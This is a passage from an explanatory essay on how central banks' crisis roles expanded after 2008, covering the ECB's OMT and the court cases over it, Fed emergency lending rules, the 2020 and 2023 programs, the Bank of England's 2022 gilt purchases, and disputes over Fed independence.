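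The Bundesbank was right about the taxpayers and the weakness of the diagnosis, but less convincing about what should have happened instead. Weidmann did not believe that the financial system would have collapsed without OMT, and pointed out that many euro-area countries had coped with rates of 7% or more in the past. Most of them had their own currencies then, and often higher inflation, which reduces the real burden of debt. In the example, a country paying 7% interest with 6% nominal growth would need a surplus of only 1.1% of GDP.

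### Who else could have acted

The ESM was too small to make the same promise. It could lend up to €500 billion, while Italy and Spain together owed nearly €3 trillion. Governments had also set aside up to €100 billion of rescue money for Spain's banks. A limited fund can make a run worse, because investors have a reason to sell while the fund still has money. The ESM was also not yet operating when the ECB announced OMT. Germany's constitutional court allowed the country to ratify the ESM treaty six days later, and the fund opened in October.

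Some politicians wanted to give the fund a banking licence so that it could borrow from the ECB. Governments would then have decided whom to help, and the ECB would have supplied the money. Weidmann called this incompatible with the central bank's mandate, according to ForexLive.

The euro area had no treasury that could borrow on behalf of all its members. The EU could not run a deficit, and its budget was only about 1% of its GDP. Governments could have created joint bonds or a much larger rescue fund, but Germany and several others opposed sharing debts. The obstacle was mainly unwillingness, since EU leaders agreed within months of the pandemic striking in 2020 to borrow €750 billion jointly under the existing treaties. They might not have managed this in the few weeks that seemed available in July 2012, but by then governments had already had more than two years to act since the debt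 crisis began.

The ECB acted in line with the governments' stated wishes. At a summit in late June 2012, euro-area leaders had said they would do what was necessary for financial stability and would use the rescue funds flexibly to steady bond markets. Draghi praised the summit in his London speech. The day after the speech, Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany and President François Hollande of France said they were determined to do everything to protect the euro area. Jean-Claude Juncker, who chaired the euro area's finance ministers, attended the Governing Council's meeting on September 6, as did the European commissioner Olli Rehn.

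This political support counts in the ECB's favour, but it is also consistent with the Bundesbank's complaint. Governments could welcome the promise without asking their parliaments to vote for it or pay for it. They had not built a large enough fallback under elected control, and the ECB's success made building one less urgent. The veto did give parliaments some protection, because the ECB could not have bought any bonds until elected governments had approved a programme.

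### Gauweiler and the ECB's stated objective

Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, challenged OMT before Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. So did the Left Party's parliamentary group and several groups of citizens, one with more than 11,000 supporters. They argued that the German government and parliament had a duty to oppose OMT because it exceeded the ECB's powers. German law let them sue before the ECB had bought anything, whereas American taxpayers could hardly challenge the Fed's rescues at all. In January 2014 the German court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether OMT was lawful.

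The treaties give the ECB monetary policy and leave most economic policy to the member states, but they do not define monetary policy precisely. In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice looked mainly at OMT's objective and also at its means. The court took the objective from the ECB's press release, which said OMT was meant to make the ECB's interest rate policy work throughout the euro area. The court reasoned that the ECB could not keep prices stable if that policy failed in some countries, so repairing it was monetary policy. The means were lawful because the ECB's statute allows it to buy and sell bonds in the market. OMT might also help hold the euro area together, but the court considered this only an indirect effect.

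An earlier ruling made this reasoning look strained. In 2012 the Court of Justice had treated the ESM's purchases of government bonds, made on condition of reforms, as economic policy. It now held that the ECB could make the same kind of purchase, on the same condition, as monetary policy, and called the difference between the two bodies' objectives "decisive". Such a test gives an expert body a great deal of control over its own powers, because the body writes the statement of its objective.

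The judges then asked whether OMT was proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more than necessary. Because the ECB had to make technical choices and forecasts, they allowed it "broad discretion" and looked only for manifest errors, but required it to examine the facts carefully and give its reasons. Other experts disputed the ECB's account of the crisis, but the judges thought such disagreement was normal in monetary policy and did not make the account wrong. They addressed the balance between the programme's benefits and harms in one sentence, saying that the ECB had weighed the interests involved.

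The court was stricter about monetary financing. It held that the ECB must not use a middleman to get round the ban on buying bonds directly from governments. If a bank buys €1 billion of new Spanish bonds on Monday, knowing that the ECB will take them at a good price on Tuesday, the bank risks nothing and the ECB has in effect lent to Spain. The ECB assured the court that it would wait for a minimum period after a government issued bonds before buying them, and that it would not announce its purchases in advance. The judges also relied on the requirement for a rescue programme, which kept governments from treating OMT as a way to avoid fixing their budgets.

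On June 16, 2015, the EU court found OMT lawful. The German court reluctantly accepted the ruling a year later. Wieland notes in *More distance of the Federal Constitutional Court to the ECJ's reasoning on OMT would have been preferable* that the German court set limits on the Bundesbank's participation. The German court also criticised the EU court for accepting the ECB's stated objective without examining the assumptions behind it.

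### Weiss and the German ruling of 2020

The next dispute was over a much larger programme, the Public Sector Purchase Programme. In March 2015 the ECB began buying the bonds of governments across the euro area because inflation was below its target of just under 2%. By November 2019 the ECB and the national central banks had spent about €2.1 trillion. Unlike OMT, the programme did not single out troubled countries. The German court again asked the Court of Justice for a ruling, and on December 11, 2018, in *Weiss*, the Court of Justice again found that the ECB had stayed within its mandate.

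This time the German court rejected the EU court's answer. On May 5, 2020, it ruled by seven votes to one that the ECB had exceeded its powers and that the EU court had done the same by approving the programme (Freshfields, *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, 2020). It was the first time a German court had ruled this way about an EU institution.

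*ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its own judgment, sets out a stricter test. The ECB had to identify the programme's economic side effects and weigh them against the expected benefit for inflation. The purchases made borrowing cheaper for governments and improved banks' finances. They also reduced savers' income, affected tenants and property owners, and kept some failing companies in business. The ECB had to weigh these effects more carefully the longer the programme lasted, but the judges found no evidence that it had weighed them at all.

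The German judges objected above all to the word "manifest". The EU court had asked only whether the ECB had made a manifest error, gone manifestly further than necessary or caused manifestly disproportionate harm. The German judges wrote that this standard "allows the ECB to gradually expand its competences on its own authority". They did not find that the programme amounted to monetary financing, although they had concerns about how the EU court had checked this.

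They found that the ECB had not shown its reasoning, but did not find that the side effects outweighed the benefits. They gave the ECB three months to show its reasoning. If it failed, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part and plan to sell the bonds it had bought.

A good argument for the stricter test is that a €2 trillion programme changes who gains and loses throughout an economy, so a court that ignores these effects cannot tell whether the ECB has moved into economic policy. But the treaty ranks price stability above the ECB's other aims, and every change in interest rates hurts either savers or borrowers. If judges could decide how much harm to savers is too much, they would be making monetary policy themselves, with less expertise than the ECB and no stronger electoral mandate. The German court avoided this by demanding that the ECB explain how it had weighed these effects,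 without setting a standard for how good the balance had to be.

The cases also raised the question of who should decide whether an ECB measure was lawful. If every country's highest court could reject EU measures, the same ECB decision might be lawful in France and unlawful in Germany. The German court acknowledged this danger but thought it would be worse to give EU institutions the last word on the limits of their own powers.

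### How the conflict ended

On the day of the ruling, the ECB (2020) said it took note of the judgment and remained committed to its mandate. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* (2020) records that the Court of Justice answered three days later that it alone could declare an EU institution's act unlawful. The president of the Commission took the same position.

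The ECB could not openly obey a national court without damaging its claim to answer only to EU institutions, so the parties settled the dispute indirectly. In June the Governing Council discussed the benefits and side effects of its purchases and published an account. It also let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. On July 2 the Bundestag voted by a large majority that these steps met the court's requirements, and the Bundesbank went on buying bonds.

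Some of the original complainants asked the German court to enforce its ruling, but it refused in the spring of 2021. The Commission began legal proceedings against Germany that June. It dropped them in December after the German government formally recognised the authority of EU law and of the Court of Justice, though neither court withdrew its view of the law.

The ECB had to explain its decisions better but did not have to buy fewer bonds. Judges can read a treaty, demand reasons and check whether a body has followed its own procedures. They are poorly placed to judge whether panic has added two percentage points to an interest rate, and they know that a mistake could start the panic again. When the Court of Justice ruled on OMT, the promise had been calming markets for almost three years, and a ruling against it would have removed support that investors relied on.

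The litigation did limit how the ECB used its power and explained it. The ECB committed itself in court to safeguards against monetary financing, and the German judges later used them to assess a second programme. The 2020 ruling also gave the elected German parliament its first chance to examine the ECB's reasons. But neither court did much to limit what the ECB could call monetary policy.

### The successor without a veto

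In July 2022, the ECB announced the Transmission Protection Instrument. It was raising interest rates to fight inflation, and Italian rates were rising faster than German ones. The instrument lets the ECB buy a government's bonds if the country's borrowing costs rise more than its economic condition justifies. As with OMT, purchases have no preset limit and the ECB accepts equal treatment with other creditors. Unlike with OMT, it can buy bonds with up to ten years left to run.

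The new instrument does not require a country to have a programme with the rescue fund. The ECB instead considers whether the country is complying with the EU's budget rules, has no severe economic imbalances, has sustainable debt and is keeping the commitments it made in return for EU recovery money. The ECB draws on the work of the Commission and other bodies, but its Governing Council makes the final decision. By the end of 2024 the ECB had not bought any bonds under the instrument.

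Dropping the rescue programme lets the ECB use the instrument more quickly and spares governments the humiliation of asking for a bailout, but it also removes the other governments' veto. The ECB again judges whether elected governments' policies are good enough, as it did with Italy in 2011, though now by published criteria. When the Court of Justice found in *Gauweiler* that OMT would not weaken the pressure on governments to control their budgets, it relied on the rescue programme and the three-year limit on bond maturities. A court hearing a challenge to the new instrument could not rely on either safeguard.

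## Limits on central banks after 2008 and how they held

European judges left the ECB's powers largely unchanged. In the United States, however, Congress in July 2010 rewrote the legal clause that the Fed had used to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG.

### The 2010 amendment of Section 13(3)

Under the old clause, the Fed could lend to any "individual, partnership, or corporation". Since the amendment, which was part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform law, it may lend only through a program "with broad-based eligibility". A program does not qualify if it is set up to help a single company avoid bankruptcy, which was the purpose of the AIG loan, or to take assets off a single company's balance sheet, as Maiden Lane did for Bear Stearns.

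Under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, the Treasury secretary must approve every Fed emergency lending program before it opens. Borrowers must be solvent, and their collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. The Fed has seven days to tell Congress whom it is helping and on what terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law also made the Fed publish its lending records after a delay and required Congress's auditors to examine the programs.

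Congress left the Fed to define "broad-based" more precisely. Legislators from both parties complained that its first draft was too loose, and the final rule of 2015 required that at least five firms be eligible. Congress also created an alternative to rescuing large financial firms that fail. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take over such a firm and wind it down with money borrowed from the Treasury, and other large financial firms must cover any shortfall.

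These rules would have prohibited the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues, but not the commercial paper program or TALF, because Congress barred the Fed from rescuing individual firms while leaving it free to choose which markets to support. Jeb Hensarling, the Republican chair of the House Financial Services Committee, said the law had "tried but failed to rein in" the Fed's emergency lending. The House passed bills in 2015 and 2017 to restrict this lending further, but neither became law. According to the Congressional Research Service, Janet Yellen, then chair of the Fed, warned that tighter limits would leave it almost powerless in an emergency.

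The Treasury's veto is weaker than it looks. Paulson supported the Bear Stearns and AIG rescues, so having the power to veto them would not have stopped either. The veto does make a presidential appointee share the responsibility, but Congress still has no vote.

Congress also took away one of the elected government's own tools. The rescue law of October 2008 barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again. When savers rushed to withdraw from these funds in March 2020, the Treasury could not repeat its guarantee, so the Fed lent to banks that bought the funds' assets. Congress temporarily lifted the ban nine days after the Fed announced this program. The ban had left the central bank with more to do, though legislators had good reasons to dislike the 2008 guarantee.

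### Congress pays for the Fed's lending in 2020

The Fed opened six programs under Section 13(3) between March 17 and March 23, 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses and investors sold almost anything for cash. The Treasury secretary approved each one. Four closely resembled programs from 2008. The other two were set up to buy the bonds of large companies, either from the companies or from investors. The Congressional Research Service describes these two as unlike anything the Fed did in 2008.

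President Donald Trump signed the CARES Act on March 27, after the Senate passed it 96 to 0. It gave the Treasury $454 billion to cover losses on Fed programs that supported lending to companies, states and cities. Congress also instructed the Treasury to seek a program for firms with 500 to 10,000 employees. The table shows the programs that used this money, in billions of dollars.

| Program | Who could benefit | Treasury commitment | Maximum lending | Fed lending or purchases |
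|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond programs | Large companies | 75 | 750 | 14 |
| Main Street Lending Program | Small and mid-sized firms, nonprofits | 75 | 600 | 17 |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility | States, cities, counties, some public agencies | 35 | 500 | 7 |
| TALF | Investors buying bundles of loans | 10 | 100 | 4 |
| Total | | 195 | 1,950 | about 42 |

The Treasury put up $35 billion to cover the first losses on the Fed's loans to states and cities. If the Fed had lent the full $500 billion and 5% had not been repaid, the Treasury would have lost $25 billion and the Fed nothing. If 10% had not been repaid, the Treasury would have lost its whole $35 billion and the Fed the other $15 billion.

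The Fed used about 2% of the total capacity. For the corporate bond programs, this was largely a sign of success. Companies found private lenders again soon after the announcement, much as Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs fell before the ECB had bought anything in 2012. Boeing asked for government aid for its industry in March, but at the end of April it sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors. For mid-sized firms, the low figure looks more like a failure. These firms could not sell bonds, and the banks that made the Main Street loans had little reason to lend to doubtful borrowers because they had to keep 5% of each loan. The municipal program charged more than cities would pay in a normal market, and only two borrowers used it, the state of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

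This was far more democratic than the rescues of 2008. Congress chose the broad groups of borrowers, approved the money and accepted that the public might lose it. The Fed did not have to interpret an old statute broadly or ask the Treasury for a letter of support.

The Fed still ended up with tasks it had previously refused. In 2011 Bernanke told senators that the Fed had no intention of getting involved in state and local finance. In 2020 the Fed and the Treasury were deciding which cities could borrow from the Fed. They first required a population of more than a million, which excluded Atlanta, Baltimore and Detroit, and later lowered the minimum to 250,000. Congress had not set a minimum, and there is no technical way to determine the right one.

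The Fed gained these tasks because elected politicians found it useful, not because nobody else could act. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion law within two weeks of the president's declaration of a national emergency, and it had the Treasury lend to airlines directly. Legislators used the Fed for the other loans because $195 billion could support ten times as much lending that way.

### The dispute over closing the programs

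On November 19, 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election, Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin wrote to Fed chairman Jerome Powell. Mnuchin refused to extend the programs that used CARES Act money beyond December 31 and asked the Fed to return the unused money. He extended four other emergency programs by 90 days.

Mnuchin argued that Congress had meant these programs to end with the year and that markets had recovered. Others read the law as ending only new Treasury investments, which would have let the existing programs keep lending. The Fed publicly disagreed with Mnuchin, which was unusual, and said it would prefer to keep "the full suite" of programs as a backstop. Democrats accused Mnuchin of trying to limit the next administration's options. Powell agreed the next day to return the money.

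The dispute then moved to Congress, where Pat Toomey, a Republican senator, wanted to prevent the Fed from reopening these programs or similar ones without a new law. The compromise, which Trump signed on December 27, took back $429 billion and barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to back copies of any of the programs except TALF. It did not change the Fed's general power under Section 13(3). In 2021 the Fed sold all its corporate bonds, finishing by the end of August.

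Mnuchin may have been wrong about the law, and his timing looks suspicious, but the episode shows that the 2010 amendment gave elected governments real power. The Fed wanted to continue the programs, but they had an end date, so the Treasury could close them by declining to renew them. Stopping a program with no end date would have been much harder, because the 2010 law requires the secretary's approval to open a program but gives the secretary no clear power to close one.

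### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and had invested much of their deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value as the Fed raised interest rates. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. More than 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit on federal insurance.

On Sunday, March 12, regulators also closed Signature Bank in New York and promised to protect every depositor at both banks. They used an exception in a 1991 law. The exception requires two-thirds votes by the boards of the FDIC and the Fed, and then a decision by the Treasury secretary after consulting the president. Shareholders got no protection. The FDIC recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge on other banks.

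The Fed opened a new program under Section 13(3) the same evening, with the Treasury secretary's approval and $25 billion of backing from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Any bank with federal deposit insurance could borrow for up to a year against government-backed bonds, which the Fed valued at what they would pay at maturity. If rising interest rates had cut the market value of a $100 million bond to $85 million, a bank could still borrow $100 million against it. If the bank then failed and the bond sold for $85 million, the Fed would have to recover the remaining $15 million from the bank's other assets or the Treasury's backing.

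The program met the requirement to be broad-based, since thousands of banks could use it. It is more doubtful that it met the requirement for adequate collateral. The Fed could point to its claim on the borrower's other assets, but that claim is worth least when the borrower has failed. Bagehot would have accepted the bonds but not recommended the low interest rate. By January 2024, some banks were making a profit by borrowing from the program and leaving the money on deposit at the Fed. Lending peaked that month at about $168 billion, and the Fed raised the rate. It stopped making new loans in March 2024, as planned.

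The 2010 rules held in 2023, and the Treasury gave its approval within a weekend. But this was a mild test, because lending to banks has always been the Fed's business and the government already had a system for closing them. Congress had companies like AIG in mind when it banned rescues of single firms, and the Fed did not have to choose between that ban and the collapse of a giant insurer in either 2020 or 2023.

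### The Bank of England and the pension funds

The Bank of England reversed its crisis intervention unusually quickly. On September 23, 2022, Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold British government bonds, known as gilts, and interest rates on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in three trading days.

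Many pension funds had invested in gilts with borrowed money. A fund with £100 million of its own might borrow £200 million to hold £300 million of gilts. If gilts fall by 20%, its holding is worth £240 million and its own stake only £40 million. To restore the original ratio of debt to its own money, it must find £40 million in cash or sell £120 million of gilts. When many funds sell at once, prices fall further and they have to sell more.

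On September 28 the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-term gilts a day until October 14, or up to £65 billion in total. The government agreed to cover any losses. The Bank bought only about £5 billion in the first eight days because it rejected offers it thought were too expensive. In the last week it doubled the daily limit and added inflation-linked gilts. Pension funds asked for more time, but the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, told them on October 11 that they had three days left. The purchases ended on schedule at £19.3 billion. The Bank began selling the gilts on November 29 and had sold them all by January 12, 2023, at a profit.

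The announced end date helped the Bank stop, since the funds hurried to raise cash before it. But the Bank also had a strong monetary policy reason to stop. Inflation was close to 10%, and the Bank was raising interest rates and preparing to sell the gilts it had bought in earlier years, so buying more worked against its policy. In 2020, by contrast, the Fed's bond purchases served both to calm markets and to support a weak economy, so the Fed had a reason to continue once markets were calm.

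The pension funds' problem was also limited. They needed a certain amount of cash, and they had other assets they could sell if given a few weeks. The elected government dealt with the original cause. Truss dismissed the finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, on October 14, and three days later his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts. Here the government had the power and the time to act all along, but at first it was unwilling.

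The Bank therefore succeeded partly through luck. Long-term rates had been climbing again in the week before the deadline, and if Truss had kept the tax cuts, Bailey might have had to choose between breaking his word and letting funds collapse. The deadline also put pressure on the government, although the Bank, unlike Trichet in 2011, did not send it a list of policies to adopt.

The Bank of England sold the gilts it had bought, but it continued to act as a backstop for firms other than banks. In January 2025 it opened a permanent facility for lending to pension funds, insurers and similar firms when the gilt market is in trouble.

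### The Fed's balance sheet since 2007

The Fed's emergency loans were repaid, but it has not unwound most of its bond purchases. Its balance sheet was below $1 trillion before the financial crisis, $4.2 trillion just before the pandemic and $9 trillion at its peak in 2022 (Derby, 2026, *Fed's Warsh says any balance sheet policy change won't be a surprise*). By July 2026 it had fallen to $6.7 trillion. The table adds some intermediate figures.

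| Date | Total (trillions of dollars) | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2007 | 0.9 | |
| End of 2008 | 2.2 | Emergency loans and swap lines |
| End of 2014 | 4.5 | Three rounds of bond purchases |
| August 2019 | 3.8 | The Fed did not replace all its maturing bonds |
| February 2020 | 4.2 | New purchases after a shortage of reserves |
| April 2022 | 9.0 | Pandemic bond purchases |
| July 2026 | 6.7 | The Fed again let bonds mature, until late 2025 |

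The economy has also grown, so these figures exaggerate the change. The balance sheet was about 6% of annual GDP in 2007, more than a third at its peak and about a fifth in mid-2026.

The Fed's balance sheet grew by $4.8 trillion between early 2020 and its peak. The 2010 amendment had almost no effect on this growth, because it covers loans and the Fed buys government bonds under its ordinary powers. The programs that Congress had funded and argued over accounted for at most about $42 billion, less than 1% of the growth. The Fed needed neither the Treasury secretary's approval nor money from Congress for the rest.

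Reversing bond purchases is technically hard because banks have come to rely on the reserves from past purchases as emergency cash, partly to meet regulators' expectations. In September 2019, after the Fed had let its holdings shrink for two years, banks ran short of reserves and some overnight interest rates briefly rose to about 10%, so the Fed started buying again. In December 2025 it once more ended a long reduction and began buying short-term government debt to keep reserves from running low. Derby reports that some Fed officials think they could shrink the balance sheet further by letting banks hold less emergency cash, but that this might make the financial system less stable. Campbell (2026), in *As the Fed rethinks its balance sheet, all eyes are on liabilities*, reports that academics and analysts also see such changes as essential.

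The purchases have also had a quasi-fiscal cost. Much of what the Fed bought during the pandemic paid less than 2% a year. When it raised interest rates to fight inflation, it had to pay banks more than 5% on the reserves it had created to buy those bonds. It lost about $114 billion in 2023 and $78 billion in 2024, and stopped paying profits to the Treasury. No legislator voted for this expense. The higher tax revenue from any growth the purchases produced can fairly be counted against these losses, but nobody can measure that revenue precisely.

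### The charge of overreach, and Buiter's view

Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the 2008 crisis, became one of the Fed's best-known critics. In his April 2025 lecture *Commanding Heights*, he argued that the Fed had damaged itself by buying bonds long after the emergencies had ended. In his view, the purchases gave the Fed a role in fiscal policy, which made politicians more likely to interfere with its decisions on interest rates. He also argued that Congress found it easier to spend because it expected the Fed to keep borrowing costs low.

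Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, made a similar case later that year in *The Fed's New "Gain-of-Function" Monetary Policy*. The title compares the Fed's bond purchases to laboratory experiments that make a virus more dangerous. Bessent wrote that the purchases had enriched people who already owned assets and blurred the line between the central bank and the government. He wanted the Fed to use them only in real emergencies and in coordination with the rest of the government. He also called for an independent review of the whole institution.

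The claim about government borrowing has some support. The Fed's holdings of Treasury debt grew by about $3.3 trillion between February 2020 and the spring of 2022, roughly half of the increase in federal debt held by the public (which includes the Fed's holdings). But Congress evidently does not need low interest rates to borrow, since the government ran deficits of more than 6% of GDP in 2023 and 2024, when the Fed was reducing its holdings and its interest rate was above 5% for most of the time.

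The economist Willem Buiter, a former member of the Bank of England's interest rate committee, had criticized central banks on some of the same grounds a decade earlier. In *Central Banks: Powerful, Political and Unaccountable?* (2014), he wrote that they should stay out of quasi-fiscal operations and political debates, and that the treasury should guarantee any central bank activity with a material risk of loss. But he had a different explanation for how they had gained so much power. He argued that governments had been unable or unwilling to fight the slump with taxes and spending, which left monetary policy as the only tool in use.

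Buiter also defended something that Bessent and Warsh criticize. In *The Simple Analytics of Helicopter Money* (2014), he showed that when a government spends more and the central bank permanently creates the money to pay for it, demand always rises, even with interest rates at zero. In a slump with rates at zero, cheaper government borrowing is part of how the policy works. This answers the criticism well for 2009 or the spring of 2020, but it does not justify what the Fed did in 2021, the year for which Warsh's criticism is strongest. The Fed was still buying $40 billion of mortgage securities a month that year, while house prices rose at record rates.

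### Warsh and a new accord with the Treasury

In July 2025 Warsh called for a new accord between the Fed and the Treasury, named after their agreement of 1951. During the Second World War the Fed had held the interest rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5% so that the government could borrow cheaply, and the 1951 accord freed it from that duty. Warsh proposed that the two institutions agree on how large the Fed's balance sheet should be and explain this to investors. Such an agreement could free the Fed from fiscal policy again, but it could also give the Treasury a say in how many bonds the Fed holds, which would be closer to the arrangement that the 1951 accord ended.

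Warsh took over as Fed chairman in May 2026. At a conference in Portugal on July 1, he said that the Fed's large balance sheet "borders on fiscal policy" and that he still wanted it smaller. Derby reports that Warsh also said he was open-minded about how to proceed, and promised that any change would come slowly and after public discussion. Warsh said it had taken the Fed about 18 years to get into this position.

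Bessent and Warsh, who made the charge of overreach, now have partly conflicting aims. If the Fed sells $1 trillion of bonds, other investors must hold them and will probably want a higher interest rate, but Bessent wants long-term rates to fall. The Treasury can help lower them by issuing fewer long-term bonds or buying some back, though International Business Times' *Bessent Wants to Bring Treasury Yields Down. Warsh Could Complicate the Plan* (2026) notes that a sustained effort might need the Fed's cooperation.

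Some investors suspect that this cooperation has begun. *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape* (Brooks, 2026) reports that long-term rates rose sharply after Warsh sounded relaxed about inflation on July 29, and that the Treasury responded with a highly unusual plan to buy back bonds. On August 28 Warsh gave a much tougher speech on inflation, and long-term rates steadied. Brooks reads the speech as a step toward managing long-term rates for the Treasury's benefit. Brooks also describes a simpler explanation, which is that inflation was not falling fast enough and a central banker who says so will usually calm bond investors. The accord in the title refers to how the two institutions behaved, not to a signed document. On the balance sheet itself, Warsh publicly committed in July only to a slow and open review.

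### The Supreme Court and the president's power over the Fed

The seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire a governor. He cited allegations that Lisa Cook had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. Cook denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged her with a crime.

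On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases on the president's power to dismiss officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overturned a 1935 precedent and ruled six to three that Congress may not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal at will. The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach dozens of similar agencies (*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026).

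The Fed is the exception. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four not to let Trump remove Cook while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts may review a president's reasons, that the threshold for "cause" is substantial, and that a governor must have notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The majority also held that protecting governors from removal without cause is constitutional. It noted that the founders had kept the country's first national banks out of the president's control because even a "suspicion" of political manipulation could ruin public confidence in a currency.

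The ruling does not decide whether Trump has good cause to fire Cook. The for-cause protection is also less secure than the outcome suggests, because the government had not challenged it in this case and the majority addressed it only in response to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, thought the question of the protection deserved "much more than a few paragraphs" and saw a "serious tension" with the ruling in *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The dissenters in *Slaughter* asked why the Constitution would make an exception only for agencies that influence monetary policy.

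Roberts wrote in a footnote that the majority, in upholding the Fed's structure and existing powers, did "not suggest" that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats this as a prohibition, but Roberts only left the question open. The footnote still adds a legal reason for Goodfriend's old worry that a central bank with fiscal tasks would lose its independence. Emergency loans to banks are probably safe, since Roberts listed the lack of a lender of last resort among the causes of the panics before 1913. If Congress gave the Fed a permanent role in regulating the finances of cities or mid-sized firms, a future court could hold that the governors' protection does not extend to that role.

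Roberts had also noted that Trump could try again if he gave proper notice. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook refused to appear, and her lawyer called the committee a "façade" for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration has set the hearing for December 14, Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports.

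Warsh and Bessent predicted that overreach would cost the Fed its independence. The Fed has come under attack, but the attack has had little to do with rescues or bond purchases. Trump wants much lower interest rates, and removing Cook could give his appointees a majority on the board (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). Setting interest rates is the task for which economists originally wanted central banks to be independent, and the Fed would have had to refuse Trump even if it had never bought mortgage securities.

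## Why the central banks' role expanded

Warsh and Bessent blame the Fed for taking on too much, whereas Buiter blamed governments for leaving it too much to do. Each view could be right about only some cases, so the table compares eleven of them. Few of these operations lost money, so the sixth column shows who would have borne a loss.

| Case | Tool | Who else could have acted | Why they did not | Legal basis | Who stood to lose | Did the role end? |
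|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns, 2008 | Loan to buy its assets | Treasury, Congress | Treasury unable, Congress too slow | Section 13(3) | JPMorgan, then the Fed | Yes; Congress banned such rescues in 2010 |
| AIG, 2008 | Loan for a stake in the firm | Treasury, Congress | Treasury unable, Congress too slow | Section 13(3) | The Fed, later also the Treasury | Yes; banned in 2010 |
| Commercial paper, 2008 | Purchases through a Fed company | Treasury | Too slow, too little money | Section 13(3) | The Fed | Yes, but revived in 2020 |
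| TALF, 2008 | Loans to investors | Treasury, Congress | Able, but used the Fed | Section 13(3) | Treasury, then the Fed | Yes, but revived in 2020 |
| Mortgage securities, 2008 | Purchases | Treasury | Able, but did less | Ordinary powers | Treasury on defaults, the Fed on prices | No |
| Swap lines, 2008 | Dollars for foreign central banks | Treasury | Unable; its fund was too small | Ordinary powers | Foreign central bank, then the Fed | No; five are permanent |
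| Ireland, 2010 | Control of ELA | Irish and other governments | Ireland unwilling to ask | ECB statute, Article 14.4 | Irish state | No; used again in Cyprus and Greece |
| Italy, 2011 | Bond purchases | Euro-area rescue fund | Too slow | Ordinary powers | Euro-area central banks | Yes; OMT replaced it |
| OMT, 2012 | Promise to buy bonds | Euro-area governments jointly | Mainly unwilling | Ordinary powers | Euro-area central banks | No; a successor followed in 2022 |
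| Companies and cities, 2020 | Loans and bond purchases | Treasury, Congress | Able, but used the Fed | Section 13(3), CARES Act | Treasury, then the Fed | Yes |
| UK pension funds, 2022 | Gilt purchases | UK government | Unwilling at first | Ordinary powers | Treasury | Yes, within four months |

Elected bodies were unable to act or too slow in five cases: Bear Stearns, AIG, commercial paper, the swap lines and the Italian bonds. In the other six, they could have acted but were unwilling or preferred to work through the central bank. The usual explanation, that nobody else could act in time, therefore covers only about half the cases, though the count depends on how one divides them.

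All the lending under Section 13(3) ended, partly because loans come due and the programs had end dates. The Fed's mortgage purchases and swap lines and the ECB's promise to buy bonds used ordinary powers, and all outlasted the emergency in some form. The Bank of England also used ordinary powers in 2022, but it announced an end date and kept to it.

### Tucker and Rajan

Paul Tucker blames the expansion on an imbalance of legal duties. A central bank must use its limited powers to pursue its mandate, while elected politicians have far wider powers and almost no duty to use them. In *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes*, Tucker (2022) imagines a minister and a central banker who meet after a severe shock and agree that both should act. After the central banker leaves, the minister's advisers list the obstacles, including cabinet colleagues, the majority in parliament, donors and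 the party's base. The minister asks what will happen if the government does nothing, and the advisers reply, correctly in Tucker's view, that the central bank will do more.

Tucker wrote in the Economics Observatory's *Do we need a new constitution for central banking?* that finance ministries around the world had worked this out since the 2008 crisis.

The economist Raghuram Rajan, who became governor of India's central bank later in 2013, put more of the responsibility on central bankers. In *A step in the dark* (Rajan, 2013), he told an audience of them that a central banker who "offers himself as the only game in town" becomes exactly that. Politicians with only bad choices are glad to let the central bank act. Because the central banker must sound confident, he cannot admit that the new tools are untested, and the public then asks why the bank is not doing more.

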